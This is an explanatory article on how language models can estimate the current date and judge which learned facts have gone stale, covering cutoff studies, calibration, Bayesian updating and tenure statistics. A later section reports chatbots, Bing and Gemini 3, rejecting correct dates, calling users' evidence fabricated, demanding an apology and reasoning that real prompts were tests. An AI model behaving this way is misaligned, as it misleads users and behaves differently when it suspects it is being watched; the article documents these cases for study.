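# How AI systems should reason about world changes since their training cutoff

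## Training cutoffs and facts that change

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a large body of writing, which its developer collects up to a date called the training cutoff. People use the model for months or years afterwards. In that time governments fall, people die and prices change, but the model has no information about these changes unless someone supplies it. If it names a prime minister who has since left office as the current one, its answer is stale, meaning it was once right but no longer is.

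A model's training data has no text from after its cutoff, so the model has to judge how likely it is that a fact it learned still holds, whether to look it up, and how far to trust what it finds.

### How a model comes to hold facts

During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the training software feeds the model text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If thousands of documents name Paris as the capital of France, the weights come to make "Paris" the likely continuation of a sentence about the French capital. The model stores facts as tendencies like this one, without recording their dates or the pages they came from.

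*Knowledgeless Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to build a model that holds as few facts as possible. The method replaces the name of every person, place and event in the pretraining text with a placeholder, then trains a model with the same architecture from scratch. This removes the names that the model would otherwise link facts to.

Models forget facts during pretraining as well as learn them. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models picked up knowledge in the first 20,000 training steps, then kept both learning and forgetting, with the largest share of facts learned in the last 20,000 steps. Research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) shows that larger models recall more. The same review reports that adding new facts by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts) is slow and can make a model invent things. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often fails to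 learn that B is A.

A model's knowledge stops at a date partly because further training can damage what the model already does well, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), developers rarely make major updates to a model after release because of this risk and because retraining large models is impractical. They release a new model instead.

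### Two cutoff dates

A model's training text contains nothing, or almost nothing, from after its training cutoff. Its reliable cutoff is the earlier date up to which its knowledge of events is good. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes both. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page gives a reliable cutoff of August 2025 and a training cutoff of January 2026. That model came out in February 2026 and remains in service as an older option. The *Claude Haiku 4.5* page, for an earlier model, lists February 2025 and July 2025, the same five-month gap.

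A model often knows little about the last months before its training cutoff, because people write about an event for years after it happens, in retrospectives, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. A training collection that closes in January holds only the first reports of what happened in December, and training has few chances to adjust the weights to a fact that appears in few documents. Old text in the collection can also make a model's knowledge less current than its official cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (2024), by Cheng and colleagues, estimated "effective cutoffs" from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. It compared perplexity on texts from different months and looked for the month that the model predicted best. On *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose as expected in early 2020, when the web data in the models' training collection ended. In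 other cases, the effective cutoff differed from the official one. As Pęzik and colleagues summarise the finding, recent web crawls contain a good deal of outdated content, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss many of them.

Pęzik and colleagues measured training cutoffs using only models' answers, without access to their probabilities. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write about 8,400 candidate questions based on news reports from 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates when the average grade dropped. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

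| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Dates at which scores dropped | Questions refused after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

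Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell from 1.25 before February 2023 to 0.93 over the next 22 months and then to 0.05, so its declared cutoff marks the end of a long decline. Some of the first drop may reflect caution rather than ignorance, since the model's refusal rate also rose from 29% to 47%. GPT-OSS-120B is more worrying because its grades fell ten months before its declared cutoff, yet it still answered about two thirds of the later questions, with an average grade of 0.19. Asking the models for their cutoffs did not help. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B named September 2021.

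A single cutoff date is also a simplification because a model can be up to date on one subject and years behind on another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested versions of OLMo2, an open model with a cutoff around 2023, on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways. The answers did not all match the same year.

Newer models may have a smaller gap between the two cutoff dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and gives June 2026 for both dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026, without specifying which of the two it is.

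Even if the gap were closed, the problem would remain, because elapsed time, the time between the training cutoff and a question, keeps growing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with a June cutoff (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026), so the model was more than four months behind on its first day. A question put to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in December 2026 comes about ten months after its training cutoff and fifteen months after its reliable cutoff, and Anthropic has said that it will not retire the model before February 2027.

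### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching outside documents, usually by web search, and adding them to the user's question before the model answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts from the same old facts. OpenAI recommends web search, and search through a customer's own files, as the way to give a model information about events after its training cutoff. There is some evidence that models use information better when it is in the prompt than when they are trained on it. *The Future of Facts* cites work in which models drew inferences such as reversals much better from text in the prompt than from fine-tuning.

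A developer can also write news into the prompt by hand. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models for almost three weeks to comply with American export controls. Claude Opus 5, which has a training cutoff of May 2026, had not learned about this in training. Anthropic added a notice to the model's system prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted. It includes the dates of the suspension, an instruction not to deny that it happened, and a warning that the situation may have changed since. This method works for a single event, but developers can't use it to cover every election and death in the world.

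Search can provide far more current information, but only if the model uses it, and some questions do not look as if they depend on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with a likely cutoff of October 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The question did not mention time. The European Union had made 15 its legal limit in February 2024, but the model answered from older, higher American thresholds and did not suggest that the rules might have changed.

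### Which facts expire

Some facts are permanent, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Others usually hold for years and then change in a day, such as who a country's prime minister is. The exchange rate between the euro and the dollar changes within seconds, so an AI system can't use a figure from its training text to answer a question about today's rate. A time-sensitive fact is any fact that can stop being true, however quickly or slowly that happens.

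The same information can be permanent or time-sensitive depending on its wording. "Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany in June 2015" will always be true, but "Angela Merkel is chancellor of Germany" stopped being true in December 2021. Training text is full of present-tense sentences written at many different dates, and users ask questions in the present tense too. The model has good evidence for the dated version of a fact, but must infer whether it is still true. That inference requires estimates of how often facts of that kind change, called the hazard rate, and how much time has passed.

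### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

Credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A model might give credence 0.8 to the claim that a certain minister is still in office. Calibration is the match between a model's credences and how often the claims are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives credence 0.8 are true. We need to check many claims to judge this, because we can't tell from one claim whether 0.8 was the right number.

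The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good a set of credences is. For each claim, take the difference between the credence *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Square it, then average over all *N* claims:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a model last read about ten officials two years ago. Five are judges with life tenure, all still serving, and five are ministers, three of whom are still in office.

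| Credence that each official still serves | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | (10 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 1 for everyone | (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 for everyone | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 for judges, 0.6 for ministers | (5 × 0.0001 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 | 0.12 |

Blanket doubt scores worst here, even below assuming that nothing has changed. A credence of 0.8 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since eight of the ten still serve, but the last row scores better because it reflects that ministers leave office more often than judges do. So besides being calibrated, a useful model has to distinguish claims that are likely to be out of date from those that are not.

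If a claim has a true probability *q* of holding, the expected score for an estimate *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. This matters for training and testing because estimates that are too high or too low make the score worse on average.

### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

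posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone last visited a restaurant two years ago, and about one in five such restaurants closes in that time. The prior odds that it has closed are then 1 to 4. The person calls on a Friday evening and nobody answers. That would happen 90% of the time if the restaurant had closed and perhaps 15% of the time if it were open but busy, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. The posterior odds are 6 to 4, or a 60% probability that the restaurant has closed. It would still be rash to tell a friend that it has.

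The prior odds that a fact has changed depend on the fact's hazard rate and the time since the model's training cutoff. The likelihood ratio comes from what the user or a search result reports. Prior odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so a model that is certain its facts still hold will reject every report of a change, including the true ones.

A model can reject a real change because it conflicts with its training text. For example, it might dismiss the news that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, because that text described him as in office. It can also make the opposite error and accept an invented change, such as the false report of Donald Trump's death, and so discard information that was still true.

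Crude fixes for one error tend to cause the other. If developers train a model to defer to whatever it reads after its cutoff, it will stop denying real events but start repeating hoaxes. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the instructions the company gives the model in its apps, says that without search, the model should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it cannot verify. This avoids both errors but leaves the user without an answer until someone looks the matter up.

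Deaths and changes of office are good test cases for how a model handles facts that change. Each has a date, so a tester can tell whether it happened before or after the model's cutoff, and an outsider can check it. Mistakes about them do harm, as when a pension office stops paying someone who is alive or a citizen writes to an official who left a year ago. A defeated president can return to office, but death is permanent, so a report that a dead person is active again usually means there is a mistake somewhere in the records. Governments have also long kept registers of deaths and eligible voters, and auditors have measured how often these list a living person as dead or miss a death.

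## How a model can estimate today's date

To work out how much time has passed since its training cutoff, a model has to subtract that cutoff from today's date, and it can get either date wrong. Many developers put today's date in the prompt, but some programs that call a model leave it out. The model's weights don't change after release, so they can't track the time. Without a date in the prompt, the model has to estimate it from its training cutoff and how long developers usually keep models in service.

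### Why models place their own cutoff too early

The thin coverage of recent months can mislead a model about its own cutoff. Suppose websites publish 100 pages about each month's events as they happen, then 10 more every month for the next three years. Training data collected through the end of December 2025 would contain 100 pages about that month and 340 about December 2023. A model that places its cutoff where its knowledge starts to thin out will guess too early.

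Old copies of pages also make a model's training cutoff seem earlier than it is. The training text of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but *Dated Data* found that these models were best at predicting the 2019 versions of Wikipedia's most-edited pages. OLMo2's training text runs to 2023, but the year that most often follows the word "In" is 2008 in the main stage of pretraining and 2010 in the final stage.

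Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their training cutoffs and compared the answers with the developers' published dates and with the dates when the models' scores on news questions dropped. Of the 23 models with a published cutoff, six gave that date and 17 gave an earlier one. The median answer was nine months too early, and at least nine models were off by more than a year.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last measured drop |
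|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same official cutoff, yet their answers are two years apart, so thin coverage can't be the whole explanation. Some models may be repeating a date from their training text. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the web contains many copied conversations that mention it. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and the open model OpenChat 3.5 all gave that date. All four Llama models in the test gave the exact date Meta published, although their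 scores had dropped months before that date. Meta probably supplied it in fine-tuning or the prompt.

The measured cutoff dates come from a procedure called PELT. It sorts a model's grades by event date and splits the sequence into stretches, each with its own average. Extra splits always bring the averages closer to the individual grades, so PELT applies a penalty for each split and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than the penalty. A split followed by a much lower average is a probable training cutoff.

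The grades contain some noise. A model can correctly guess the winner of a tennis match, and the grading model might give high marks to the answer that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although he died that March. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, too few to hide the drop. On a sample of 500 questions, the automatic grades agreed well with those of two human graders.

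Refusals are harder to deal with, because if a developer trains a model to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff, its grades will fall at that date even if its training text runs later. The early drops are also difficult to interpret. For 12 of the 35 models, from nine companies, the first drop is in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops reflect separate phases of training, but nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase in the same month. The cause may be something the models share, such as the public web data or the questions in the test.

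### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

A model's choice of verb tense also implies a year, which can differ from the year it gives when asked. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Stanford, August 2026) measured both.

For the verb-tense task, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1987 there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" treat 1987 as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The year implied by verb tense is the first year *y* for which

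*p*(was or were | *y*) < *p*(is, are or will | *y*)

They tested this on 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned into assistants. The implied year missed the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method of *Dated Data*. Eight of the implied years were too early, four were right and one was too late, so on average they were about eight months too early. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months, and more than half of the remaining error came from a single model that was five years off.

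The tense a model uses seems to come from simple patterns in the training text. OLMo2's pretraining has two stages, the second on a smaller, better-chosen set of documents. From the first stage to the second, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller of two OLMo2 models and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The researchers also counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the text, and the year implied by these counts rose too.

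The researchers got quite different results when they asked directly for the current year, using ten wordings such as "As of today, what is the year?" The base versions of OLMo2 gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, with only about 5% probability on their answer. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models answered 2023 every time, with 50% to 60% probability.

To find out why, the researchers changed the fine-tuning examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the smaller model answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. So the year a model gives depends heavily on the years in its fine-tuning examples, and a confident answer isn't evidence that the model has worked out the date.

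They then tried to change the year with a system prompt, "The current year is", followed by one of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The best-known result is for OLMo2-1B, a very small model, after extra training with such prompts. It stated the prompt's year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense implied that year in only 1.7%. Results for larger and newer models varied widely.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Year implied by tense matched |
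|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, trained with year prompts | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Other methods did no better at changing both years together. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight attempts. Direct edits to the weights could change the stated year or bring the implied year within six years of the target, but an edit that changed one barely affected the other.

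These percentages make the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Most of the 351 years are decades from the model's cutoff, whereas a real user's question usually comes a year or two after it. OLMo2-1B's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so it could not match most of the targets, though both years matched when the prompt gave 2029.

The task also measures only which verb the model predicts after "In 1987 there", so it doesn't show whether a model that has the right date will treat its list of government ministers as two years old. The study's test of recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, is the closest it comes to everyday questions. The base OLMo2 models named the holder or host that was current at their cutoff in 4% of cases and an older one in 81%. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the time, and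 25% of their responses were current. These prompts did not include a date, so we can't tell whether one would have helped. The study does establish that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence about the rest of a model's output.

Larger commercial models can also fail to treat the present as the default. A person who hears "in December" normally takes it to mean the most recent December. The blog post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* put its title question to GPT-4.1 and asked for a one-word answer, which was "Yes". The model also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on the 7th. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning behaved similarly. One-word answers leave no room to reason, so the test shows only a model's first associations, which may differ from what it would conclude after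 some thought.

### Estimating elapsed time without a date

A model with no date in its prompt can still make a reasonable estimate. Suppose its developer releases it *L* months after the training cutoff and people use it for *U* months, asking questions at a steady rate. The average question then arrives halfway through the period of use:

average elapsed time = *L* + *U*/2

If a model is released 6 months after its cutoff and used for 18 months, this gives an estimated gap of 6 + 9 = 15 months. Individual questions arrive between 6 and 24 months after the cutoff, so a model that assumes no time has passed is always wrong.

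Six months is a fair middle value for *L*. Pęzik and colleagues list both a declared cutoff and a release date for 23 models, and the median gap between the two is seven months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, just over four months later. Anthropic also promises there not to retire the model before June 9, 2027. With *L* at 4 and *U* at 12 or more, the average elapsed time is at least 10 months.

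| Cutoff to release | Period of use | Pattern of questions | Average elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | steady | 10 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | steady | 15 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | steady | 21 months |
| 6 months | 36 months | steady | 24 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | falls evenly to zero | 12 months |

The last row allows for users who switch to newer models. If the number of questions falls linearly to zero between release and retirement, the average question arrives a third of the way through, so *U*/2 becomes *U*/3. But some models last much longer than 18 months, which moves the estimate later. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose August 2023 cutoff was almost three years earlier.

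A model doesn't know in advance how long it will be in use, and averaging over the possibilities takes some care. Suppose half of all models serve for 12 months and half for 36. The average service life is 24 months, which suggests an elapsed time of 6 + 12 = 18 months. But at the same rate of questions, a model that serves three times as long answers three times as many of them. Three quarters of all questions therefore go to the long-serving models, and the average is

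6 + (¼ × 6) + (¾ × 18) = 21 months

Uncertainty about how long a model will be in use should push its estimate of the date later.

The same reasoning gives probabilities for the current year. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026 with a June cutoff, 18 months of steady use would end in May 2028. About a tenth of the questions would arrive in 2026, two thirds in 2027 and just under a quarter in 2028. If the prompt contains no clue, 2027 is the best guess and 2026, the year of the cutoff, is the least likely. This method would give the wrong year to a user who asks in December 2026, so the model should present its answer as an estimate and drop it when better information arrives. A log file dated March 2027, for example, would rule out every earlier date unless the timestamp was wrong.

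All this starts from the model's cutoff, and models tend to put that too early. If a model's guess about its cutoff is typically *b* months early, the corrected estimate is

today's date ≈ guessed cutoff + *b* + *L* + *U*/2

Grok-3 gave October 2023 as its cutoff. Adding 15 months gives January 2025, which is before the model's release. Its declared cutoff was November 2024, so the right value of *b* is 13 months, which moves the estimate to February 2026. A model whose error is unknown could use the median correction of nine months from the 23 models above. Nine months would be too much for a model whose developer has supplied the exact date, since six of the 23 needed no correction.

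The correction shifts the estimated cutoff and the estimated current date by the same amount, so the elapsed time stays at 15 months. The model also needs to allow for the thin coverage of the last months before its cutoff. If its reliable cutoff is five months before its training cutoff, its good information about many facts will be about 20 months old when the average question arrives.

When the prompt includes the date, a model that guesses too early a cutoff will overestimate how much time has passed since its training data ended. If the prompt gave the date as December 2025, GPT-OSS-120B would count 51 months from its guess of September 2021, instead of 17 from its declared cutoff. It would then doubt many facts that were still true. Developers should therefore supply the training cutoff as well as today's date.

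### Models that rejected the correct date

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots of a chat in which a user asked when the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because it was due on December 16, 2022. It then correctly gave the current date as February 12, 2023, but said this was before December 16, 2022. Later it said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user cited the calendar on his phone, the chatbot suggested that the phone was faulty, and it finally asked for an apology. Microsoft responded that it expected mistakes during the preview.

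Bing had the right date but reasoned from the wrong one. This resembles the mismatch between stated and implied years in the Stanford experiments, though a single set of screenshots can't show that the cause was the same.

Similar reports followed about Google's models. In March 2025, a user reported on Google's developer forum (*Time craziness from the past*) that Gemini 2.5 kept giving the date as May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". In September 2025, Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. The model treated that month as the future although its documented cutoff was June 2025, so it was wrong about its cutoff and not just today's date.

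In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and dismissed his evidence as fabricated. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". The search tool was off at the time, and the model accepted that it was 2025 once a search confirmed it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

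Bayes' rule shows how a bad starting estimate can produce this behaviour. Suppose a model's training text ends in late 2024 and it gives only a 1% probability to the year being 2025 or later. A user then shows it a news page that is 20 times more likely to exist if the year is 2025 or later than if it is still 2024. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, so the model still concludes that the page is probably fake. The 1% estimate was unreasonable because, if developers take about six months to release a model, this one would receive almost no questions before 2025. It should have started by assuming that the year was probably 2025 or later. Search results that contradict a model's memory of a particular person or event are a harder problem, because the memory may well be right.

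Gemini 3 also treated late dates as a sign that someone was testing it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, reprints the reasoning summaries that Google shows to users. The prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026. When asked about the American vice president, the model reasoned that real search results were "almost certainly simulated" and continued, "It appears I'm being tested". When asked about the year's most surprising events, it considered several explanations, including a "testing mode", a wrongly set clock and a request for predictions. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem in these cases was wasted computation.

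*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, from November 2025, describes the same behaviour in editing work. When the writer asked for help with a nonfiction newsletter about AI, the model treated it in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Both posts rely on one user's examples, so they show that the behaviour occurred but not how often.

A model's mistake about the date can affect its final answer. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool describes asking for help with a website about a current war. The model offered to add references, but every link the user checked was broken. The model then explained that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several current links.

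The suspicion may come from training text. Anything written before a model's cutoff about a later year has to be a forecast, a plan or fiction, so the model may learn to associate those years with invented material. A comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that the suspicion may also come from Google training Gemini to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides false instructions or claims in the text a model reads. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

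Whatever the cause, it is a mistake to infer from a date after the training cutoff that the prompt is a test. Every real question comes after the cutoff, so if a prompt in genuine use has a correct date, the probability that the date is after the cutoff is practically 1. The probability in a test can't be higher than that, and some tests use old dates. The likelihood ratio in favour of a test is therefore at most 1, and a later date should leave the odds of a test unchanged or lower them slightly. For example, a prompt from February 2026 is normal for a model with a cutoff in early 2025. A date 40 years after the cutoff would suggest a test, because hardly any model stays in use that long.

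## How quickly facts about people and offices go out of date

Once a model has estimated the elapsed time, it also needs an estimate of how quickly facts of a given kind change. Statisticians describe this with two quantities. The survival function, *S*(*t*), is the probability that a fact true at the start is still true after time *t*. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a fact that is still true becomes false.

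### Turning a hazard rate into a probability

The simplest case is a hazard rate that stays the same. Over a short time Δ*t*, a share λΔ*t* of the facts that still hold will fail, so the survival function falls at a rate proportional to its own size:

d*S*/d*t* = −λ*S*

Every fact holds at the start, so *S*(0) = 1 and the solution is *S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*). The probability that a fact has changed is the rest:

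P(changed) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

If facts have a constant hazard rate λ, they last 1/λ on average. An office whose holders stay for four years on average therefore has a hazard rate of 0.25 per year. After 15 months, or 1.25 years, the chance of a new office-holder is 1 − exp(−0.25 × 1.25), about 27%. Multiplying 0.25 by 1.25 gives 31%, which is too high because it counts people who have already left as if they could leave again.

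If a person has a 10% risk of dying within a year, we can find their risk over 15 months by first converting that probability to a hazard rate. The rate is −ln(0.9), or 0.105 per year, so the chance of death within 15 months is 1 − exp(−0.105 × 1.25), about 12%.

Fifteen months is the average time since the cutoff in the earlier example, where questions arrive 6 to 24 months after it. Averaging the formula over that range gives 26% for the four-year office instead of 27%, so using the average time makes little difference for facts that change this slowly.

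Small risks add up when an answer contains many facts. If each of ten facts has an independent 1% chance of having changed, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. With fifty facts it is almost 40%. So even when a model has good reason to trust each fact in a long list, it may be wrong to say the whole list is current.

That calculation treats the facts as independent, and facts about a government often aren't. If all ten could only change together, the chance of any change would be 1%. Suppose each of 20 ministers has a 27% chance of having left. The chance that the whole cabinet is still in place is 0.2% if ministers leave independently, 73% if they leave only when the government falls, and somewhere in between for real cabinets.

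### How long leaders and chief executives stay

The four-year figure is close to the historical average for national leaders. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of the people who actually held power in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It counts the prime minister in a parliamentary system and the president in a presidential one. The average time in office was 1,523 days, about 4.2 years, but the median was 729 days.

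Those two numbers can't both come from a constant hazard rate, which would put the median at about 1,056 days. The data also contain more very short and very long tenures than a constant rate would produce. The shortest-serving 5% of leaders lasted less than three weeks, compared with 11 weeks under a constant rate, and the longest-serving 5% lasted more than 16 years, compared with about 12 and a half.

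The average term is a better guide than the median to whether an office has changed hands since a model's training cutoff. If nine of a country's leaders serve one year each and a tenth serves nine years, the median term is one year, but on a random day there is a 50% chance that the long-serving leader is in power. The office changes hands ten times in 18 years, or once every 1.8 years on average, which is the average term. A hazard rate calculated from the Archigos median would give a 35% chance of change after 15 months, compared with 26% from the average.

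Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* counts 59 chief executives who left the large American companies in the S&P 500 in 2025, or about 12% of those companies' chief executives. Small (2026), in *CEOs of Major Companies Are Being Replaced at a Record Pace*, uses data from the same recruitment firm and reports nearly one in nine. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026) counts 234 departures that year across all the stock indices the firm tracks, 21% above the eight-year average.

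Counting departures is a more reliable way to measure turnover than averaging the tenure of the people who leave, because that average depends heavily on who happens to leave that year. O'Kelley and Combe (2026), in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, report that chief executives who left in the first half of 2026 had served 9.0 years on average, up from 6.6 a year earlier. If turnover had followed those averages, it would have dropped by 27%, but departures fell by 14%, from 118 to 101.

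The table below turns these and other figures into chances of change after 15 months, assuming a constant rate.

| Office | Evidence | Hazard rate per year | Chance of change after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leader, 1875–2004 | average of 4.2 years | 0.24 | 26% |
| Leader in the most democratic systems | average of 3.1 years | 0.32 | 33% |
| Leader in the least democratic systems | average of 5.2 years | 0.19 | 21% |
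| British prime minister, 1979–2010 | four in 31 years | 0.13 | 15% |
| British prime minister, 2016–2026 | five in ten years | 0.50 | 46% |
| S&P 500 chief executive, 2025 | 59 departures | 0.12 | 14% |

The British figures come from GZERO Media's *The shrinking shelf life of a British prime minister*. The count for the last ten years covers the completed terms from Theresa May to Keir Starmer. A model that learned the rate of turnover from the period of Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair would be far too confident about who is prime minister now. But five terms is too small a sample to assume that the recent pace will continue. An estimate between the two rates is probably best.

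The rows on political systems come from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*. They scored countries from 0 to 1 by how many supporters a leader needs in order to stay in power, with free democracies near the top. They then fitted a Weibull model, which lets the hazard rate change with time in office:

*h*(*t*) = *p*λ*t*^(*p*−1)

The risk of removal is constant if *p* is 1 and falls over time if *p* is below 1. The estimates imply a *p* of about 0.99 for the most democratic systems and 0.51 for the least democratic. With *p* at 0.5, an autocrat's risk of removal is half as high after four years as after one, and a quarter as high after 16. The model covers removal by people inside the country and leaves out deaths in office and foreign invasions.

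Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute the decline to loyalty. Supporters who have survived an autocrat's early purges expect to keep their privileges, so they have a reason to defend him. The decline may also occur because weak autocrats fall early, leaving only the strong ones. Either way, a model asked about an autocrat should consider how long that person has been in power. Time in office matters much less for a democratic leader.

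### Age and illness

The risk of death rises steeply with age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, gives the chance of dying within a year at every age. The 15-month figures here use the rate for a person's starting age for the first 12 months and the rate for the next age for the last three.

| Age | Man, one year | Man, 15 months | Woman, one year | Woman, 15 months |
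|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 90 | 15.9% | 19.9% | 12.9% | 16.2% |

The 10% risk in the earlier example is that of a man of 86 or a woman of 88. Treating the rate as constant causes little error over 15 months but a large error over ten years. If a man's yearly risk stayed at what it was at 80, he would have a 44% chance of dying before 90. In the life table, only 19,063 of every 50,785 men alive at 80 reach 90, so the actual chance is 62%.

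A model also has to use the person's age on the day of the question. If an article from 2022 gives a man's age as 78, his yearly risk of dying was 4.5% then. In 2027 he would be 83, with a risk of 7.5%. A date of birth is more useful than an age because it stays correct.

For most leaders, losing office is a much bigger risk than death. The Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) found a median age of 63 among 186 national leaders. A man of that age has a yearly death risk of 1.4%, compared with a historical rate of 24% for national leaders leaving office. The balance is different for Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon, who is 93 and has ruled for nearly 44 years. His time in power suggests a low risk of removal, but an average American man of his age has a 27% chance of dying within 15 months. When a fact can end in several ways, the hazard rates for each way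 add together.

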